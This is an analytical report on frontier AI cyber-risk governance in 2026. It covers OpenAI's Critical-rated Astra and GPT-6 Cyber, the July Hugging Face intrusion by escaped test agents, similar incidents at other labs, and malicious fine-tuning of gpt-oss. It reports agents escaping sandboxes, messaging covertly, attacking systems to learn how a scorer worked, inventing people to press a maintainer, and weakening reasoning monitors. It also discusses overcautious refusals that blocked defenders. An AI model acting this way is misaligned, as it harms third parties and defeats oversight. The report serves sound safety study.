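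Classifiers around the hosted model are meant to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Some also use the model's internal activity as well as its text. For Astra, OpenAI also improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations, which should make it harder to hide an attack by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI checks that jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing no longer work and has its own testers look for new ones. The September post gives no catch rate for the classifiers, so it's unclear how much they add to the 91.5%.

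OpenAI also applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers high-risk. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from these users, and OpenAI monitors more of their activity. Staff look for abuse after the fact and respond to new jailbreaks around the clock. OpenAI published no figures on how well these measures work either.

These checks sometimes stop legitimate work. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the checks could interrupt long-running tasks and even work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API just stops.

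The last safeguard against misuse is restricted access. When the rollout began on 3 September, OpenAI withheld the most advanced cyber functions from the general version. It planned to offer them first to a small group of testers and later to others through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals. In August, OpenAI had divided the programme into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for customers who attack systems to test them (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Many defenders had been struggling with frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), which covered the launch of GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted users.

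### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a successor to that model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model is trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI rates it Critical and offers it only to selected Daybreak Red customers, with wider access to follow. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI has tightened its identity and account-security requirements, and the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Customers can still opt out of having OpenAI train on their usage.

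GPT-6 Cyber's ability to find software flaws helps defenders, but attackers would want the same findings. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity. OpenAI sent Mozilla proposed patches along with the reports. In the Linux kernel, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. In a mock power plant run by the security company Dragos, it found two unknown flaws in software that manages settings for protective relays, which trip circuit breakers when something goes wrong.

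On a test called RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and failed only one, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused every task. The separation between the access tiers therefore worked on this test, but because Astra refused every task, the result doesn't show whether it could have completed them.

Without the instructions OpenAI uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber also avoided exploiting services outside its authorised scope in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The failure rate fell from about 1 in 18 to about 1 in 1,400. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber had no failures. Staying within scope matters nearly as much as the attack scores because companies run the model on their own networks.

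Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the refusals removed. They have a point, since an attacker with a weaker model that always complies may accomplish more than a defender whose stronger model refuses some of the work. But this supports admitting more vetted defenders to the upper tier much more than it supports loosening the general version, because attackers can use that version too.

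### Keeping Astra within its instructions

A model that can break into hardened systems can do harm without a malicious user, as the July intrusion had shown. OpenAI therefore tested whether Astra would keep to its assigned task. It took the hardest problems from the evaluation its agents had been running in July and planted decoy targets (honeypots) in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, where an automatic reviewer rejected one of its actions, Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

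The improvement was smaller on less artificial work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software or services the victim relies on. Nobody had requested the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

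OpenAI's honeypot test and AISI's simulation ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in opposite order. This may be partly because OpenAI counted attempts and AISI counted completed attacks. In AISI's simulation, Sol may have attempted attacks as often as Astra but succeeded less often. That doesn't explain why Astra, which made no attempts in OpenAI's test, completed an unrequested attack in more than a quarter of AISI's runs. OpenAI had modelled its test on one known incident, and a perfect score on it seems to be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other situations. The released version of Astra may behave better than the one AISI tested, but AISI's figure is still a reason to rely more on monitoring than on alignment training.

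OpenAI monitors the model in stages during development. Detectors check its internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If the system finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep going for up to an hour after the activity surfaces, which is a long time for a model that can chain exploits. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A similar system automatically stops suspicious activity when customers use the model.

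Part of this monitoring depends on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than before under some adversarial conditions. Campus Technology calls this unusual because the model is also more capable and better aligned overall. The detectors that read internal activity and the checks on actions don't depend on the written reasoning in the same way, but they now have to compensate for weaker monitoring of that reasoning in the first model that OpenAI considers capable of Critical harm.

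### A model held back for its behaviour

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

This decision was about the successor's failure to respect limits, not about dangerous capability, since OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating. OpenAI had presented respect for limits as Astra's great improvement. Good behaviour in one model evidently doesn't carry over to the next, even when the version number barely changes, so OpenAI has to test for it again each time.

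The framework has no threshold for a model that ignores its limits. Under the framework, a model's obedience counts only as one possible argument that the safeguards are good enough, alongside monitoring and restricted permissions. OpenAI could have argued that the other safeguards made up for GPT-6.1 Astra's unreliability, but it seems to have decided against that. That decision is the best evidence that its leadership will withhold a product on safety grounds, though it came from judgement rather than the Critical rating.

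### Safety cases and reviews at each threshold

OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. On 28 September it proposed moving the main safety check earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

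Safety cases come from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer has to explain why a system is safe enough despite what capability tests show it can do, so critics can challenge specific steps in the argument. For example, OpenAI would have to argue that its monitoring catches an agent that leaves its sandbox, and that step would be weaker because Astra's reasoning is less readable.

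Safety cases usually concern deployment, but OpenAI wants to apply them to training. That makes sense after July, when the harm came from models still under test. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. For now, a training run could go ahead with documentation that falls short of a full safety case.

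In November OpenAI proposed extending repeated checks to the whole industry. On the 22nd its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the 30th by OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each new level. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This is a sensible starting point given what OpenAI had found with Astra.

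OpenAI favours using perplexity, combined with other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure is better. The measure is general and takes little compute, but the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

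Perplexity also doesn't track any particular danger, because it measures text prediction in general. GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra at most cyber tasks because OpenAI specialised it, yet the two models' perplexity might hardly differ. Assessing the danger of cyberattack would therefore depend mostly on the other evaluations. OpenAI also doesn't say who would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play.

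### Whether Critical still works as a limit

OpenAI responds that its framework is meant to limit risk, not capability. In the change log of the 2025 version, it wrote that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. On this view, OpenAI must build stronger safeguards for a model rated Critical, and may release the model once those safeguards are good enough. OpenAI adds that defenders should have such models before attackers do.

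The rating changed how OpenAI acted. Within four weeks of first suspecting Critical capability, the company had stopped part of its own work, extended its monitoring and withheld Astra's strongest cyber functions. It also told the public what it had found. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without any cyber threshold, so a company can make a similar decision on judgement alone, but outsiders have less basis for holding a company to account when it has no threshold.

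The rating is much weaker as a limit on release. The September announcement doesn't specify any result that would have kept Astra off the market. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, but a reader can't tell whether 80% would also have been enough. The rating requires OpenAI to take precautions, but OpenAI currently decides when they are sufficient. Under the framework, staff must set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. If OpenAI published those thresholds before testing, the Critical rating would become a limit that outsiders could check.

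Most of those precautions depend on Astra running on OpenAI's servers and would be lost if the weights were published. Under the framework, releasing weights counts as a change that can require new reports, and testers should retrain an open-weight model as an attacker might. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. The framework does not ban publishing a Critical model's weights outright, but OpenAI's case for releasing Astra could not justify publishing its weights.

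The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If an open-weight model matches Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, as Peter Haigh expects, OpenAI could meet the last condition with very few safeguards, because almost any hosted service is better protected than a model whose weights are public.

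## The Hugging Face intrusion: closed models that were not contained

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI held the weights and no customer had access, but the model still did harm outside the company.

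### From a training run to another company's servers

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the behaviour began in May, when agents that should have worked in isolation during training runs started leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. Some also found a way onto the internet. One OpenAI team noticed signs of both in late May. When the agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July, the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the messages. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and cyber testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

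The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it, and by the evening of 8 July some of them had set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents used the research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already offered to the public with safeguards.

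The agents divided the work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others recruited agents for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. On 11 July agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next day they had taken credentials from several of its internal systems.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI, which ran the agents and held their records, had no alert until 19 July, when the agents also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds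 that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

### Why the agents attacked

Most of the agents on the message board had tasks they couldn't solve. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Many were probably impossible, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

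Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden strings. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of each run and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the runs for cheating, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

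OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating to earn reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI suspects that the communication came from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. If that is right, a stronger sandbox would have addressed only part of the problem.

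The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent's refusal does little when hundreds of others carry on. Even if 90% had refused, about 50 agents would still have continued.

OpenAI had also run the test without many of the safeguards that surround its public models. When it later put a model in the ChatGPT setup, with the usual instructions, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour after the incident, so they may do worse on a failure that nobody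 has seen yet.

The independent investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which set the dates, agreed the questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI responded, so OpenAI's account of those matters has no outside confirmation.

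The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. This model had itself taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The participation figures seem fairly reliable because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that sent them, but their account of motive is less certain.

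### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open.

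In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

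Anthropic first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it largely withdrew that explanation after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop also looked like luck, because it continued in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

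In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. OpenAI relies heavily on the same kind of monitoring, which worked in its retrospective tests partly because the agents' reasoning described their actions so openly.

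The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Six runs out of 141,006 isn't a failure rate, because the first review left out some runs that had internet access and may have included many that didn't.

AISI's case gives a better idea of how often agents misbehave when they have internet access, because AISI gave them that access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, though, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

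In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some prompts wrongly led the agents to think their task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. All this happened between 25 and 28 July, just after OpenAI announced its own incident. AISI admits it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner.

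Meta had a similar failure. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. METR (2026), however, reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no agents hacking third parties.

The one open-weight model among these cases did the least damage and didn't attack anyone. Frontier Security, an American company, reported in August that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had left its test environment. Frontier had built the environment with free software from AISI, which took no part in the test. According to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026), K3 found that it could reach the code-sharing site GitHub, downloaded the test's official files and searched them for answers.

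Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that K3 lacked the necessary guardrails, while AISI blamed Frontier's configuration (Insurance Journal, 2026). Both explanations can be true, because the settings left a connection open and K3 used it to cheat. But the test is poor evidence that K3 is less restrained than competing proprietary models. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8% (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also did far worse things than look up answers when their filters were off.

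### What private weights can't contain

Keeping weights private stops outsiders from running or altering a model. It doesn't restrain an agent that the developer connects to a network, because the agent can do harm through the network even if its weights stay private. Private weights did help OpenAI afterwards, because nobody else had a copy of the research model. OpenAI stopped the runs, quarantined the model and made stricter rules before it released GPT-6 Astra.

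Scaling policies use testing to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. In July the testing itself caused the harm, before OpenAI had a result on which to base that decision. Thorough elicitation makes this more likely because testers switch off filters, choose very hard tasks and allow large computing budgets. OpenAI found that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning drove most of the incident. A smaller budget would probably have made the test safer, but the score would have been a less reliable guide to what an attacker could achieve.

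Developers may still be able to test such models safely. In the cases at Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Frontier, the internet connection was already open, by mistake or by choice. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. Testers can check their connections, tell agents which systems are off limits and watch the runs as they happen. OpenAI's case is more worrying because the company had tested its sandbox beforehand, and the agents still got past it through previously unknown flaws. A sandbox therefore shouldn't be the only protection, although one case can't establish how often agents will get past one.

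Publishing the weights doesn't avoid this problem either. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 and gives it tools has to build their own sandbox, as Frontier did. A proprietary developer has to get containment right in its own laboratory and with a few partners, while thousands of users of an open-weight model may each have to do so separately.

### Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face first sent its records to proprietary models through their commercial interfaces. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's. Anthropic's filters are deliberately broad, and refusals like these are one drawback.

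Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company.

So an open-weight model helped a real defender when the proprietary models Hugging Face had tried would not. But the case is weaker support for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the logs despite being some months behind the frontier in cyber skills. Hugging Face needed a capable model it could run itself, and one was already available. Nobody has compared GLM-5.2's analysis with what a stronger model would have produced.

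Hugging Face isn't a neutral source, because its business depends on people sharing models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly defends open models, and Nvidia has agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports. But in July the company was careful to write that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

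Vetted access to a proprietary model might have done the same job. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse a much larger set of records from the same incident, after OpenAI raised their usage limits. If Hugging Face had been one of Anthropic's selected partners for Mythos 5, it might have avoided the refusals.

Hugging Face would have needed that access before the attack, however. The intruders moved through its systems over a weekend, and a provider vetting a stranger in an emergency can't easily tell a defender from an attacker posing as one. A defender can also lose access, as Anthropic's partners had a month earlier under the export control order.

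Confidentiality is harder to solve. With a hosted model, Hugging Face would have had to send records of the attack, and the credentials in them, to another company. It didn't yet know where the attack came from, so if it had chosen a vetted service from OpenAI, it would have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company whose agents were attacking it. A provider could reduce this problem by letting customers run a proprietary model in an environment the provider can't see into, but the provider would then lose much of its ability to monitor misuse.

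Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf gave a further reason at the Slush conference in Helsinki in November. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the company had tried several models before it moved to one it could adapt to security work. An open-weight model can also be retrained quickly and isn't subject to a provider's limits.

Vetted access would therefore probably have dealt with the refusals, but not with confidentiality or dependence on the provider. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. This is sensible advice for a company with its own AI engineers and plenty of computing power. A small business with neither would probably gain more from being approved in advance to use a hosted service.

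## gpt-oss: testing an open model as an attacker would retrain it

Hugging Face could analyse the July intrusion on its own machines because Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, together called gpt-oss, under a licence that lets anyone adapt them. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller has about 21 billion and can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

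### Why the released version is the wrong one to test

Google and Meta estimated the possible harms of their open-weight Gemma and Llama 3 models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates measure only the released version of a model, which a determined attacker would modify. They wrote the study at OpenAI, which used it in deciding whether to release gpt-oss.

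The difference was large on one test, which consists of long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. Human experts scored about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, and that score alone would have made the model seem harmless in this field. After OpenAI retrained it, the model scored higher than the experts.

People had already trained the refusals out of many open models and put these "uncensored" versions online. An attacker with more skill and money can also train a model to be better at the harmful task. Ordinary users who improve a model for laboratory science or security testing may unintentionally make it more useful to attackers too. OpenAI therefore did both kinds of retraining itself, as a test called malicious fine-tuning. It measured the results and kept the retrained weights private.

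### How OpenAI set up the worst case

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The imagined attacker has a generous budget, of the same order as the cost of OpenAI's final training run, although it would not cover the research behind that run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which comes to about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

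OpenAI first added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then made one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model to search the web while reasoning and to work on specialist problems. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. It blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating.

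OpenAI left out the third field in its scaling policy, AI systems that speed up AI research. The model was well short of the High threshold there, and the researchers thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a proprietary model it had judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what attackers could get from the hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. It also compared the retrained model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that it did not retrain.

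### What the retrained model could do

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was strong on written knowledge but weaker at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. In this table, "strong expert" means an expert at the 80th percentile.

| Biology test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on making a biological weapon | Above the expert baseline of about 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
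| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | Above a strong expert's 63%, but not above the experts' consensus score of 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Below the median expert's 42% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Below a strong expert's 36.4% | Worse | Significantly better |

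The one-point lead over o3 is probably noise. The model card, which uses the release version of gpt-oss, puts o3 ahead on that test as well.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further sets of questions with OpenAI. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. In a wider assessment that included design tasks and manual attempts to draw out dangerous help, SecureBio rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

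Retraining made much less difference in cybersecurity. On the professional challenges, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five small simulated networks, and no model completed a scenario without hints.

The original model had complied with every cyber request in the tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access hardly helped either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model usually failed through poor planning, such as waiting on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, and more practice at hacking puzzles does little to fix this.

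An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, repetition helps less. With invented values of 10% for p and 100 attempts, success is almost certain when α is 1, but the chance is only 65% when α is 0.5.

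The researchers estimated, from a curve fitted to the actual results, that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts because nobody would see the failures. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after retraining. The conclusion is well supported for cybersecurity, where the model couldn't finish a single small network. The margin looks thin in biology, because the retrained model performed close to o3 and OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in July 2025. The main evidence that gpt-oss belonged below High in biology was its weakness at laboratory troubleshooting and its inability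 to read images.

### Objections from the reviewers

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory troubleshooting and created a test based on unpublished procedures, which the model could not have seen in training.

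OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test to let the model produce several answers and choose the best. OpenAI had tried this on part of the tests and expected little further gain.
- They wanted to remove the test on published lab procedures from the risk criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI said this would leave a large gap.
- They wanted a comparison with proprietary models that counted each refusal as a score of zero. OpenAI replied that proprietary models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in tasks that make up most of its tests.

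The third is the most relevant to the decision to publish. Attackers gain more from an open model if hosted services refuse the same work. OpenAI's reply is fair for these tests, but it also means they can't measure how much an open model adds where a hosted one would refuse.

The study probably underestimates the worst case for several reasons, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Their cyber training data contained no real zero-days, and their tools were basic compared with systems that divide an attack among several agents. They also didn't put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. That omission may matter less, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a proprietary model of similar general ability that was trained on about twice as much biology data.

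OpenAI measured the strongest capabilities its own staff could get out of gpt-oss in mid-2025, but the weights will still be available when attackers have better training methods and tools.

### The argument from marginal risk

Besides citing the High threshold, OpenAI argued for release on the grounds that gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already do with other open models. If a criminal can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding gpt-oss protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits.

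On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss and given it web access, while the three other models had neither advantage. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the real difference was probably smaller than the difference in scores.

But gpt-oss did significantly better than competing models at finding errors in unpublished lab procedures. The models also remained furthest behind experts in practical troubleshooting, so progress there may matter more than a few more points on tests of written knowledge. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may slightly increase biological risk, but claim that it doesn't significantly advance the frontier. That claim depends on which differences they think matter, and someone who gave the error-finding test more weight could reasonably disagree.

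The baseline also changed while OpenAI was working. At first its main comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, which the retrained gpt-oss generally beat. Then Alibaba and Moonshot AI released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and both were competitive with gpt-oss on biology in OpenAI's follow-up tests. The same weights would have counted as a larger advance if OpenAI had published them a few weeks earlier. Marginal risk therefore depends partly on when a model is released, and a developer can lower it by waiting for a competitor to release a similar model first.

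### Five small steps

Wallace and colleagues recognise a deeper problem with the argument, which is that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any single release standing out. Critics of marginal risk often compare this to a ratchet, because each release raises the baseline for the next and nobody can lower it again.

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and real danger begins at 50. Five developers then release open models in turn, scoring 43, 46, 49, 52 and 55. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds only 3 points to the best open score, yet together they have raised that score by 15, and the fourth release has passed 50. A rule that allows any release within 5 points of the best open model would permit all five.

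Noise in the tests makes this worse. Some of the margins of error in the gpt-oss study were several points wide, so a real advance of 3 points might not show up. All five developers could then honestly report finding no significant difference from existing models.

One answer is to keep an absolute limit alongside the marginal comparison, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which had to stay below High after retraining. In the example, a limit at 50 would stop the fourth release even if it were only a small advance. This answers the objection for a developer that keeps to its limit, but the limit doesn't bind other developers. OpenAI's own limit could also change, because its scaling policy allows weaker safeguards in some cases after a competitor's release.

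Supporters of publication can also reply that one developer's restraint achieves little, because if the fourth developer holds back, another may publish a model that scores 52 a few months later. That may well be true, but every developer in the series can say the same, and if all of them act on it, the baseline rises to 55. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its unconditional pledge to pause. Holding back would still give those guarding against misuse some extra months, so restraint has a benefit, though a limited and temporary one.

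A more technical reply is that a higher test score may not mean more harm. A model that scores 15 points higher on written questions may make no difference if an attacker still can't carry out one essential laboratory step. But a gain of 3 points could also remove the last obstacle. This uncertainty is a good reason to test the specific steps that hold attackers back, but it doesn't justify ignoring small advances.

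A developer could also measure every release against a fixed starting point. With the baseline held at 40 and the same allowance of 5 points, the second release would fail at 46. But this rule can block a model even when equally dangerous ones are already free to download, in which case blocking it protects nobody. An absolute limit on the retrained model seems better. Below that limit, it is sensible to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of a release.

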